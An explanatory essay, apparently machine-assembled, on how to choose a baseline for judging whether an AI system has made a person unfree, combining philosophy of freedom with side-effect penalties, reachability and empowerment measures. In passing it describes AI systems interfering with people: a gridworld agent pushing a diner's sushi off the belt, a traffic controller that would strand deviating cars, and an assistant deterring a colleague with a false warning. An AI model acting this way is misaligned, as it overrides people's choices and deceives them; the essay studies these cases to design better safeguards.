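# Baselines for judging whether an AI system has made someone unfree

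## What is claimed when an AI is said to make someone unfree

An AI system makes a person unfree, as political philosophers usually use the word, when the person cannot do something and the AI accounts for the inability. Any such claim compares the person's situation with a baseline, another situation in which they could have done more. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about when an inability counts as unfreedom. More recently, AI safety researchers met a similar difficulty when they tried to penalise AI systems for side effects, because they had to decide what to measure an effect against.

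Suppose an office has one large meeting room. Marta asks an AI assistant to find her a place for Thursday at three, and the assistant books the large room, which only the badge of the person who booked it can open. Her colleague Owen had planned to meet a client there then and now cannot. Has the assistant made Owen less free?

The room was open on Wednesday morning and Owen could have taken it, so he has lost an option he had then. But if the sales team would have booked the room within minutes had the assistant done nothing, Owen would have found the door locked anyway. He would also have found it locked if Marta had made her own booking, since she always takes the large room. If an office rule required the assistant to hold the room for any client meeting on the shared calendar, where Owen's was listed, then he is worse off than he would have been had the assistant followed the rule.

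These answers are compatible. "Less free" is a comparative, like "taller", so a sentence containing it is neither true nor false until someone specifies "less free than what".

### Person, obstacle, action

Besides the comparison, speakers often leave out other parts of a claim about freedom. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argued that every intelligible statement about an agent's freedom relates a person, a preventing condition, and something the person might do or become. In his notation, x is (or is not) free from y to do z. Speakers often trust the context to supply a missing term, which can mislead. Someone who calls Smith free to leave the country may mean only that no law forbids it, while Smith has promised to stay or has no money for the trip. For the same reason, MacCallum distrusted the question of simply whether people are free. A useful answer has to include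 what they are free from and what they are free to do.

Stated in full, the complaint is that the assistant's booking makes Owen unfree to see his client in the large room on Thursday at three. He may still be free to see the client in a café.

MacCallum's form includes a baseline only implicitly, through its second term. To call the booking a preventing condition is to say that Owen's position would be different without it, and people can disagree about what "without it" means.

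### Unfreedom and mere inability

MacCallum left open what may count as a preventing condition, and philosophers have disputed that term more than the other two. Most of those who see freedom as the absence of obstacles count only obstacles that other agents bring about, which makes unfreedom a relation between persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a person who cannot leave home. The person is unable to leave whether somebody has locked the door or a snow drift has blocked it, but is unfree to leave only if somebody has locked it.

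Some philosophers reject the distinction and treat every inability as an unfreedom. *Bivalent Social Freedom* (Huseynli 2023) names G. A. Cohen and Philippe Van Parijs among them. MacCallum had already identified their reason: to someone who wants to reduce human misery, where an obstacle came from matters less than whether people can remove it and what that would take. But these philosophers still have to distinguish between causes when an AI is accused, because their claim that snow makes Owen unfree does not let them say that the assistant did.

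Those who keep the distinction disagree about how an agent must be connected to an inability for it to count as unfreedom. Friedrich Hayek required the obstacle to be intentional. Felix Oppenheim and Matthew Kramer require causal responsibility, while David Miller and Kristján Kristjánsson require moral responsibility. The assistant did not intend to obstruct Owen, so it has not made him unfree on an account that requires intention, but it may have on a causal account. People often obstruct each other unintentionally. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) gives the example of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes another traveller's favourite seat and so interferes with her plans without doing her any injustice.

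There is also a dispute about how many verdicts are possible. On a bivalent account a person is always either free or unfree to do a given thing. Hillel Steiner's definition, quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*, makes a person unfree to do an act if and only if another person's act renders it impossible; Steiner counts everything else as freedom, including feats the person could never manage. On a trivalent account a person may be neither free nor unfree. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, states it as a pair of postulates:

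- A person is free to do something if and only if he is able to do it.
- A person is unfree to do it if and only if he would be able to do it in the absence of prevention by others, and the actions of some other person, or their disposition to act, do prevent him, whether or not he tries.

Kramer cannot run a mile in under three minutes. Nobody stops him, so he is merely unable to do it, neither free nor unfree.

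He wants the middle category mainly because there are infinitely many mere inabilities. Nobody can fly around the galaxy once, or twice, or three times. If each of these counted as a freedom, everyone would have infinitely many freedoms, and no one could measure how free a person is overall. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and Its Distribution*, also defends a trivalent account and adds the case of a castaway alone on an island of fifty square metres. Nobody constrains the castaway, so a theory that counts only constraints by others implies that the castaway is perfectly free.

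On the bivalent side, Carter (2022) replies in *Freedom Without Trimmings* that bivalence does not lead to infinite freedom, and finds odd results on the trivalent side. In one that Huseynli describes, a prisoner who paralyses himself can no longer climb the wall, so the guards no longer make him unfree to climb it, and by Kramer's reckoning he may be freer than before. Ordinary speech also gives the bivalent side some support. For example, a coach can tell a slow runner that she is free to beat Usain Bolt, since nobody is stopping her.

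The choice between the two accounts affects judgements about an AI in fewer cases than the intensity of the dispute suggests. Both camps call the result unfreedom where the person could have done the thing if the AI had not acted. They disagree when the person could not have done it anyway. Suppose Owen has broken his leg through nobody's fault and cannot reach the office on Thursday. On Huseynli's bivalent account, the booking still turns him from free to unfree, because the door would stay shut even if he recovered and tried it. On Kramer's account, he is merely unable both before and after the booking.

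Kramer and Huseynli also disagree about new technology. In Kramer's example, neither Emily nor Elmer can reach a rock at the top of a hill until Elmer invents a tool for it, which he will not let Emily use. Kramer objects that the bivalent theorist must describe her as free before the invention and unfree after it, as if progress had taken a freedom from her. Huseynli replies that the invention changes nothing about Emily climbing with her own limbs, and that she is now unfree to climb with the tool. An AI system that can do new things for people but refuses to do some of them puts its users in Emily's position.

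### But for the booking

Kramer's second postulate contains the simplest test for attributing an inability, which lawyers call the but-for test. Under this test, another agent's action is a cause of the inability if the inability would be absent without that action. The assistant's booking is therefore a cause of Owen's inability to use the room if and only if he could have used it had the assistant not booked it. The test goes wrong when several causes are each enough to produce the result, a problem the sales team example suggests.

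Even when there is only one cause, it is also unclear what the assistant would have done if it had not booked the large room. It might have booked the small one, asked Marta whether the time could move, or done nothing, and Owen's prospects differ in each case. Writers on harm also have to specify the alternative. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI's decision as the expected gain in a person's welfare had the AI taken a default decision instead, so the harm can't be calculated until someone specifies the default.

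Side-effect research has a vocabulary for stating such alternatives exactly, which it takes from reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward:

- A state is the condition of the AI's surroundings at one moment. In the office it includes who holds which room and whose badge opens the door.
- An action is what the AI does at one step, such as sending a booking to the calendar.
- A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action the AI will take or the probability of each action it might take.
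- The no-op is the action of doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as having the same effect as switching the AI off for that step.

These terms let us replace "but for the booking" with "if the assistant had taken the no-op on Wednesday at ten" or "if it had followed Marta's own policy". Each refers to a definite course of events, even if nobody can be sure how it would have gone.

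### A baseline and a measure of deviation

Krakovna and colleagues were after something practical. A robot told to carry a box across a room should not break the vases on the way, and its designers cannot list in advance everything it should leave alone. Their remedy is to subtract a general penalty for impact from the reward for the task. At each step the AI receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

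Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and d measures how far s has deviated from s′. The number β sets how heavily deviation counts against success. With a suitable β, a robot will go around a vase when the detour reduces the reward only slightly, but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

The designer chooses the baseline and the measure separately, and each can cause its own faults. Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the baselines and measures they had described in small simulated worlds. In one world, the AI has to move a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere less damaging. One measure considered only how hard it had become to return to the baseline state. Either push made an exact return impossible, so both received the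 maximum penalty and the AI had no incentive to take the less damaging route. Changing the baseline did not help, but the fault disappeared with a measure that averages the loss of access over all the states the AI might try to reach. Other faults, such as an incentive to stop changes the AI had not caused, came from the baseline, and a better measure would not have fixed them.

A judgement of unfreedom likewise depends on both a baseline and a measure of how much the person's options have been reduced. If Marta says that Owen lost nothing because the sales team would have had the room anyway, she is disputing the baseline. If she says that he lost nothing because the café downstairs is just as good, she accepts the baseline but disputes how much losing one room reduces his options. The two replies need different evidence, so treating them as the same objection is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

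### Where the parallel stops

The measures used in side-effect research cannot be applied here unchanged. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that they record what an AI's actions foreclose from the AI's own perspective, not what people can do. In the office example, Owen has lost the room because he cannot cancel the assistant's booking. The assistant can cancel it at any moment, so almost any arrangement of rooms is still within its reach, and a penalty on irreversible change would be very small.

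The two kinds of judgement also serve different purposes. Designers use an impact penalty to steer a system in advance. They may keep a baseline simply because it leads to good behaviour, and nobody need be to blame for the effects the penalty discourages. A charge of unfreedom attributes a person's particular inability to an agent, and the attribution has to be correct. A large benefit does not cancel the charge. As Schmidt notes, a gaoler who holds a prisoner justly still makes the prisoner unfree to leave.

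That raises the question of whether an AI is the sort of thing one can charge with making someone unfree. Steiner and Kramer both write about prevention by other persons. Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automated decisions can free people from domination, meaning subjection to another's arbitrary power. Hamilton reports that one of their reasons is that algorithms have no wills and so cannot dominate anyone. Hamilton thinks people need ways to hold both algorithms and their developers to account, and notes that Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm may transmit its creators' will.

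A causal account reduces the difficulty. Somebody built the assistant, somebody installed it and Marta gave it an instruction, so human actions led to the locked door whether or not the assistant counts as an agent. "The AI made Owen unfree" can be short for a claim about what people did with it. This leaves open who should answer for the booking, but we don't need to settle that to ask whether the booking explains Owen's inability.

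### The possible baselines and the order of judgement

The comparisons available fall into five families:

- The pre-deployment baseline is the situation as it was when the AI was switched on.
- The inaction baseline is the situation that would now exist if the AI had done nothing since then, or had never been switched on.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the situation that would exist if the AI had acted as it did until its latest action and then done nothing.
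- The reference-policy baseline is the situation that would exist if a specified other system or person had acted in the AI's place.
- The normative baseline is the situation that would exist if the AI or its makers had done what they should have done.

Before choosing a baseline, an evaluator has to settle whose freedom is in question, which options matter and how to measure their loss. It is best to name the baseline before looking at the result. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of AI agents, uses a contract to fix the no-op, or "do nothing" baseline, in advance so that an operator cannot pick the most flattering comparison afterwards. The evaluator can then separate the AI's part from obstacles it did not create and from other causes that would have been enough without it. The last steps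 are to check whether the AI has changed what the person wants, since people may not miss an option they have stopped wanting, and whether a different baseline would change the verdict.

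## Fixing the person, the options and the measure

If we say that the assistant made Owen unfree to use the large room, we make two counterfactual claims, or claims about what would have happened if things had been different. The first is that if Owen had tried the door on Thursday at three, it would have stayed shut. The second is that if the assistant had behaved differently, he could have tried the door and got in. Kramer's definition of unfreedom implies both claims, and Schmidt's makes the first explicit by requiring a constraint that would prevent the person if she tried.

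When we ask what would happen if Owen tried, we leave the assistant as it is, including how it would respond to him. When we ask what he could have done if the assistant had behaved differently, we choose a baseline for its behaviour and ask again what would happen if he tried. Any baseline therefore requires a way to determine what would happen if a person tried, and a way to add up the answers when the person has many options.

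### Whose option, and when

The booking gives Marta a room, but Owen loses one and his client loses a quiet place to talk. Owen is a bystander, meaning a person affected by an AI working for someone else. A judgment about whether the AI has made Marta unfree does not apply to him.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, characterises a choice by its set of options, which must exclude one another, together cover every possibility, and be up to the person. Owen's options for Thursday at three might be the large room, the small room, the café, or staying at his desk without seeing the client. Pettit adds that a person can sometimes realise one option in several forms. Owen can still see the client in the small room or the café, but not in the large room. Two people can therefore disagree about whether he lost anything if one describes the option as "seeing the client" and the other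 as "seeing the client in the large room".

Options are also tied to particular times. Schmidt distinguishes the time when a freedom exists from the time when the person can act on it. At nine on Wednesday, Owen was free to use the room at three on Thursday. At ten, the assistant booked the room and he lost that freedom, although he may have learned of this only when he reached the door.

It is harder to say how likely success must be before we call someone able. Schmidt imagines a prisoner, Dave, whose cell opens with a code that he has one chance in ten million of guessing. Dave might guess it and walk out, but it would be odd to conclude that he had been free to leave all along. Schmidt therefore counts someone as free to do something only if there is a course of action that they are sufficiently likely to find and carry out, and that is sufficiently likely to work. On this view, someone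 who slips Dave a note with the code makes him free to leave, even though the lock hasn't changed. Similarly, if the booking system would release the large room to anyone who filled in a certain form, Owen's freedom to use the room would depend on how likely he was to discover the form. Schmidt accepts that no sharp line divides the unlikely from the impossible, and when measuring the range of someone's choices he weights each option by its probability instead of drawing one.

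### Obstacles that appear only if the person tries

A contributor to an online forum imagined a superintelligent traffic controller that knows which route a self-driving car will take. In one version, the controller times the lights so that this route is smooth and any other would be slower. In a second, if the car left its predicted route, some lights would never turn on and the car would be stuck permanently. The car never leaves its route, so this never happens. The contributor thought the second arrangement was definitely a loss of freedom, but doubted it was worth worrying about, since it has no effects.

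The passenger has still lost the other routes. Whether she has an option depends on what would happen if she took it, and if she took another route she would be stranded. Similarly, a prisoner in a locked cell is unfree to leave even while he is asleep and the door is doing nothing to him. The only difference is that the lock already exists, while the controller's obstacle comes into existence when someone runs into it.

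The controller's correct prediction that she will not try does not make her free either. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) finds in Thomas Hobbes the view that a hindrance makes a choice unfree only if it blocks what the person wants to do. Pettit retells Isaiah Berlin's objection that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin compared options to doors and held that a choice is free only if all the doors are open, including those the person never pushes.

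A year of traffic records would show every car arriving on time. To find the missing routes, someone evaluating the AI system would have to send a car off its predicted route or examine how the controller decides.

### Power that stays unused

Now suppose that the controller could strand any car it liked but would not strand this one, even if it left its route. Republican theorists of freedom, who take their name from the Roman republican tradition, hold that the passenger is still unfree. Pettit adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's doors. Every door is open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them at his own discretion. Anyone who walks through needs his permission, so the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge. Pettit makes the same point about a slave with a kindly master and an employee whose employer can legally fire them at will.

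Pettit distinguishes active control, where someone hinders an option or would hinder it if the person chose it, from standby control, where someone merely has the power to do so. The controller that would strand the car has active control. Liberal theorists, who define freedom as the absence of prevention or interference, also count that case as unfreedom. Carter and Shnayderman point out that liberals have always been concerned with interference that would occur if the person acted in certain ways, as well as actual interference. Pettit and the liberals therefore disagree only about power that its holder would not use.

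Schmidt distinguishes the liberal and republican views of freedom by the probability each uses. The liberal asks how likely Owen is to succeed if he tries. The republican asks how likely he is to succeed if he tries and someone else arbitrarily tries to stop him, where "arbitrarily" means that no procedure forces them to heed his interests. Suppose Owen has booked the small room, and the assistant could cancel his booking at any moment but would do so only one time in a thousand. He then has a 0.999 chance of getting the room if he tries, but no chance if the assistant tries to stop him.

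Schmidt argues that the republican probability is far too low for everybody. Almost any driver could run down almost any pedestrian, so a pedestrian would hardly ever be free to cross the road. If republicans reply that drivers do not want to, they are using the liberal probability. Pettit's 2024 paper contains another possible reply, since it counts an ability to interfere only to the extent that the holder can use it with little or no difficulty or danger. A driver who killed someone would risk prison, so the driver's ability would count for less. But an assistant that cancels bookings usually risks nothing, so this reply would rarely help when the one able to interfere is an AI system.

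In another of Schmidt's cases, Peter moves between two societies. In the first, a benevolent man named James controls everything Peter does and allows him a million options. In the second, a misanthrope named John has the same control and allows him ten. Counting only the options that nobody else controls gives zero in both, though Peter surely has more freedom under James. Schmidt notes that Pettit accepts this, and Pettit's later paper also allows interference to be compared between regimes that score equally on domination. This makes the theory more complicated, because it has two quantities to weigh against each other.

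Carter and Kramer's further reply concerns life under a powerful person. Someone who depends on another's goodwill often has to flatter him or keep out of his way. She can speak her mind and she can keep her job, but perhaps not both. A liberal who counts combinations of options will count that loss without mentioning domination. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* summarizes the reply as the claim that unfreedom is the closing of options or sets of options, and that the republican account adds no insight about freedom itself.

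The reply depends on power and interference going together. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, observes that the two sides might reach equivalent judgements because they are describing one phenomenon or two that tend to occur together, and says that his earlier criticism of republicanism left this unclear. Power and interference would not go together in an AI that had great power and a very reliable disposition not to use it. Republicans also care about probabilities. *Preserving Republican Freedom* argues that institutions should make non-domination as probable as possible. But the protection republicans want to make probable is one that would hold even if the powerful party changed its mind.

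An evaluator can report both what a system would do if people tried various things and what it could do to them. The second finding is useful even on the liberal view, because a software update can change what the system would do without changing what it could do.

### Threats and combinations of options

In the first version of the traffic example, no route is closed and the other routes are only slower, so it is less obvious what the passenger has lost. The same difficulty arises with threats. In an example that Schmidt quotes, David Miller compared a man in a cage ten feet square with a man standing in a square of the same size marked on the ground. The second man has ample evidence that someone will shoot him moments after he steps out. If only prevention makes people unfree, the man in the marked square is free to leave, unlike the man in the cage.

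Some philosophers accept this result. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, cites Hobbes, who wrote that fear and liberty are consistent, and Steiner, who denies that threats reduce liberty. Carter, Kramer and Schmidt agree that the man is free to step out, but they distinguish this specific freedom from his overall freedom, which covers all his options and the ways he can combine them. He can step out or go on living, but he can't do both. He can't do any of the things he might have done after leaving, so his overall freedom is close to that of the man in the cage.

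A person can lose combinations of options without being threatened. In Garnett's example, someone can go to the park or the beach today but lives too far from each to visit both. Schmidt uses a small calculation to show that a measure of overall freedom must count combinations. In an office version, the assistant offers Owen three rooms for Thursday and three for Friday, which makes six single options whether or not the two choices are linked. He has nine possible pairs if he can choose freely on each day, but only three if each Thursday room commits him to one particular Friday room.

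Miller objected that this proves too much. In his example, he has been giving his neighbour home-grown tomatoes and one week, short of money, asks for twenty pence. The neighbour can no longer have the tomatoes and keep the twenty pence. Schmidt replies that the neighbour does have slightly less freedom overall, since twenty pence would have bought something else, but that nobody has made him unfree to have free tomatoes. He is instead "not free" to have them, which a trivalent account treats as a middle category between free and unfree. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a fall in overall freedom is weaker evidence against anyone than it first appears. Whether Miller's price is a threat or an offer depends on what he owed his neighbour, which is a question about the baseline.

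Pettit instead treats a penalty as replacing an option X with a new option, X-minus, unless the person is indifferent to the penalty. This fits the way people talk about threats, but it makes the list of options depend on what the person cares about. The method of combinations does not depend on what the person cares about, and it also distinguishes large penalties from small ones. In Schmidt's example, a monopolist raises the price of a good by fifty pence in one case and by £100,000 in another. A buyer who can pay remains free to buy the good in both cases, but if she buys it after the larger increase, she can do far fewer other things as well.

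Combinations do not capture one kind of case. Garnett imagines that A has implanted a chip in B's heart and can kill B by pressing a button. B obeys A for five years. Then the chip fails, nobody notices, and B obeys for another five. During the second period B could defy A and live, so no combination is closed to B. Kramer similarly thinks that Kathy, a kidnapped woman who stays in an unlocked shed because she believes the door is locked, is free to leave and fails to use her freedom. Garnett agrees that B has regained something of value, but argues that B remains unfree in another way, by acting under coercion. An assistant could put Owen in this position with one false message, such as a warning that the system will suspend anyone who enters the large room without a booking.

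### Relative reachability

Someone who wants to compare Owen's position with a baseline needs a number for how much he can do in each. Krakovna and colleagues, whose penalty subtracts the AI's deviation from a baseline, recommend a measure they call relative reachability. Its building block is R(s; x), the reachability of state x from state s. This is 1 if one can certainly get there and 0 if one cannot. If delay matters, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the figure once for every step of the journey. The measure is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

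$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here s is the actual state, s′ the baseline state, and |S| the number of states. To measure Owen's freedom, we have to calculate reachability under Owen's best policy instead of the assistant's, and treat the assistant's behaviour, including how it responds to him, as part of his surroundings.

If Owen could reach all four outcomes in the baseline and the booking puts the large room out of reach, the average loss is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. If he could still get in by finding Marta and borrowing her badge, reaching the room would take three steps instead of one. With γ = 0.9, the room's reachability would fall from 0.9 to 0.729, and the average loss would be about 0.04.

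Because of the "max" in the formula, only losses count. If the assistant makes a new place available to Owen, the gain does not reduce the total. A related measure, attainable utility, uses a set of reward functions instead of states. As usually defined, it adds both gains and losses to the penalty.

### Effective empowerment

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure how much difference a person's actions make to what happens next. They used the measure to study harm to bystanders in simulated worlds. For a person in state s it is

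$$E^H(s) = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

A stands for the person's actions over the next H steps, and S_H for the state after those steps. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose Owen is equally likely to head for each of his four places and in the baseline always gets where he is going. His later state has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing his action removes all of it, so his empowerment is 2 bits. After the booking, heading for the large room leaves him back at his desk, so he ends up at the desk half the time and in the small room or the café a quarter of the time each. The uncertainty is now 1.5 bits, so the booking reduces his empowerment by half a bit.

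Yang and colleagues argue that this measure can detect losses that reachability misses. An assistant might ignore Owen's wishes and send his meeting to one of the four places at random. The assistant can still bring about any of the four, so reachability calculated for the assistant shows no loss, but Owen's empowerment is zero because his actions make no difference. The criticism is weaker if reachability is calculated for Owen instead, because his best chance of reaching each place would then fall from 1 to 1/4.

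Effective empowerment has its own weakness as a measure of freedom, because it is calculated from how the person actually behaves. If Owen always chose the café, his actions would carry no information and the formula would give zero, however many options he had. Yang and colleagues give the example of two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They describe her as more empowered even if she does not choose to leave, but by the formula that is true only if there is some chance that she will use the key. The older measure from which theirs derives avoids this problem by taking the maximum over all the ways a person could act. For Owen after the booking, it gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, whatever his habits.

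### Individual power

A third measure starts from goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed it as part of an objective for AI systems, and their paper of August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a revised version from a list of axioms. The power of person h in state s is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

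The sum runs over every goal the person might have, whether or not she has it. C_g is the probability that she would attain goal g if she pursued it, discounted for delay. If she can choose among k goals and is certain to attain the one she picks, her power is log₂ k bits. Ignoring delay, Owen has log₂ 4 = 2 bits in the baseline and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits after the booking.

The exponent ζ makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses offers four possible results, each of which the person can get with probability 1/2. The sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the café has a free table only half the time, Owen's power after the booking falls to log₂(1 + 1 + 0.25), or about 1.17 bits.

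One of the measure's axioms requires that the bits from two independent choices add when the goals cover both together. If Owen can freely choose among three rooms on Thursday and again on Friday, he has log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, twice as many as from a single choice among three. If his Thursday room determines his Friday room, he has only 1.58 bits.

C_g depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and what they expect others to do, so a longer menu can reduce a person's power. For someone who chooses with consistency β, *A Fair Objective* puts the best number of options at roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give about 2.4 bits of power. A menu of 200 would give about 0.75 bits because the person would so often pick the wrong option. False beliefs also reduce power if the model includes them. Owen's power would fall if he believed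 the warning about suspension, even though the door would open if he tried it. Kramer would object that Owen still has the freedom and has only failed to use it. Garnett, who thinks Kramer's verdict leaves something out, might welcome the result.

### The same baseline with different verdicts

Suppose that when the assistant books the large room for Marta, it also unlocks the roof terrace, which would otherwise have stayed closed. In the baseline Owen could reach the large room, the small room, the café and his desk. Now he can reach the terrace instead of the large room. He has lost access to one of five states, so relative reachability gives a loss of 1/5 = 0.2. Individual power gives no loss, since it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits in both cases. Neutrality, one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, guarantees this because it requires that only the distribution of attainment probabilities matters, not which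 goal has which probability. Effective empowerment is also unchanged if Owen is as likely to use the terrace as he was to use the room.

Each calculation uses the same baseline, so a better baseline could not remove the disagreement. The measures suit different complaints. A measure that counts only losses is the right kind if Owen says that he was unfree to use the large room, because the terrace is irrelevant to that complaint. If he says that the assistant has left him less free overall, the measure must also count the terrace as a gain.

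How much it should count depends on values, which none of the three formulas currently includes. Schmidt compares a choice among ten washing powders with a choice among ten different products. Carter has argued that the varied set contains more freedom simply because one can do more with it, so counting those further options will capture the difference. Kramer showed that this is hard to reconcile with Carter's own way of counting combinations. Schmidt concludes that a measure must count the options and also assess their quality and variety. Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave values out so that an AI need not guess what anyone wants.

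The figures also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the options. If someone splits "at his desk" into 97 states by where Owen puts his chair, his four outcomes become 100, and the loss from the booking drops from 0.25 to 0.01. Carter and Kramer would divide space and time into regions of equal size. Schmidt defends this idea as a standard to approximate but admits that nobody could do the full calculation. In practice, the evaluator can at least choose a division before calculating anything and use it for both the actual situation and the baseline.

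## Comparing with the world before the AI or without it

People who complain about a new system usually compare it with what they had before, the pre-deployment baseline. The system's supplier is more likely to ask how things would be if the system had never acted, the inaction baseline. Researchers have tested both by building them into the penalties of simulated AI systems, and each led the AI to do something nobody wanted.

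### Two definitions

Let $s_0$ be the state of the world when someone switches the AI on, and $s_t$ the state t steps later. With the pre-deployment baseline, the comparison state s′ stays the same however much time passes:

$$s'_t = s_0$$

The inaction baseline moves on with the clock:

$$s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$$

Here $s_t^{(0)}$ is the state the world would have reached at step t if the AI had taken the no-op at every step since the start. The two baselines are the same until something other than the AI, such as another person, changes the world.

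The main advantage of the pre-deployment baseline is that people can observe it. If someone saves a copy of the room calendar and the door permissions on the day the assistant goes live, anyone can check against it later without a theory of what would have happened otherwise. The disadvantage, as *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) points out, is that this baseline treats every natural change in the world as a side effect of the AI. An evaluator who used it would blame the assistant for the sales team's bookings as well as its own.

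The pre-deployment baseline can also miss losses. Suppose builders will finish a new meeting room on Thursday, and the assistant reserves it permanently for Marta's team. Owen could not use the room on Wednesday, so by comparison with that day he has lost nothing. But without the assistant, he could have used it on Thursday. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe in *Conservative Agency* that each baseline assumes something about how well the world is already arranged. The pre-deployment baseline assumes that the starting state suits what people want, and the inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way do.

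The inaction baseline leaves out changes the AI did not cause, because they would also have happened without it. But nobody ever observes this baseline, so it has to be estimated. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the AI a perfect model of what would follow each no-op, the action of doing nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) instead recorded what followed when the AI happened to try the no-op, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried it. In the small worlds they tested, this worked about as well as an exact calculation. It may work less well in an office, where far more happens that the assistant has never observed.

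### The sushi experiment

The 2018 experiments took place in gridworlds, simulated grids in which an AI moves one square at a time. One of them is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the AI's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The AI earns 50 points for reaching a goal square unrelated to the sushi. It can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or pushes it off the belt.

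Krakovna and colleagues trained the AI for 10,000 episodes using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each state. For every combination of baseline and measure, they tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300, kept the one that gave the best behaviour, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

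An AI with no penalty scored 0.8. It had no reason to take the sushi and usually left it alone. When the researchers added a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility and measured from the starting state, the score fell to 0 because the AI took the person's sushi off the belt. With the inaction baseline, both measures gave near-perfect scores.

The dish exists in the starting state. Once the person eats it, the AI can no longer reach any state that contains it, and the penalty counts this as a deviation, whoever caused it. The AI keeps those states within reach by pushing the dish off the belt. The two routes are equally long, so even a very small penalty decides between them, which may be why no penalty strength helped. With the inaction baseline, the person also eats the dish in the comparison state, so there is no deviation to prevent.

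One penalty, unreachability, avoided the fault despite using the starting state. This measure had failed the box test because it counts only a return to the baseline state. In this restaurant the AI can never restore the original arrangement, with the dish at the start of the belt and itself back in its own place, so the penalty is at its maximum whatever the AI does and does not affect its choices. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna described this as an artefact of the gridworld. She would expect such a penalty to cause interference where a return to the start is possible.

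Turner and colleagues found the same fault in a test where a pallet moves towards a person and the AI can block it. The AI stopped the pallet when its attainable utility penalty was measured from the starting state, but let it pass when the penalty used the inaction baseline.

### A definition of the interference incentive

For some time Krakovna could explain interference only by example. The 2020 paper gives a definition. Take away the reward for the task, so that the AI receives only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some other policy earns more than π′ from the starting state:

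$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

W is the total extra reward a policy can expect, with later rewards discounted. An AI with no task should have no reason to act, and if it does have a reason, the designers put it there by accident.

Krakovna and colleagues show with a world of two states how easily this happens. We can read the first state as "dish uneaten" and the second as "dish eaten". If the AI does nothing, the first turns into the second for good, but the AI can also act to keep things as they are. It earns extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown future task, which will require the dish uneaten with probability F(0) or eaten with probability F(1). Keeping the dish then pays whenever

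$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the AI has an incentive to save the dish unless future tasks that need it eaten are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need it uneaten. The threshold is this high because the AI loses very little by waiting, since an uneaten dish can still be eaten later, whereas once the person eats it, tasks that need it uneaten become permanently impossible.

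Their remedy is to imagine a second AI that has done nothing since the start. Both AIs then attempt the future task, and the real one earns the extra reward only if both succeed. If one finishes first, it waits for the other. Since the idle AI would have let the person eat the sushi, it can't complete any task involving it, so the real AI gains nothing by keeping the dish. In the sushi world, this method reduced interference from once per episode to zero. When a small neural network estimated the values, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

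Krakovna and colleagues also proved that with this filter, an AI has no interference incentive in any deterministic world, where chance plays no part. In such worlds, the filtered reward gives an AI the same incentives as the older relative reachability penalty, so the proof also supports that penalty if its baseline is inaction from the start.

### Closing off one's own options

The person at the end of the belt wants to eat the dish, which destroys it. People often use their freedom in this way to give up options they had at the start, as when they sell a house, resign from a job or delete old letters. If we judged an AI by comparison with the past, we would blame it for those losses, and an AI trained or audited by that standard would have a reason to prevent them.

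The problem may come only from measuring what the AI can reach. *Be Considerate* (2021) argues that an AI should instead consider the wellbeing and agency of everyone else affected. We can check whether that would be enough by calculating relative reachability for the diner.

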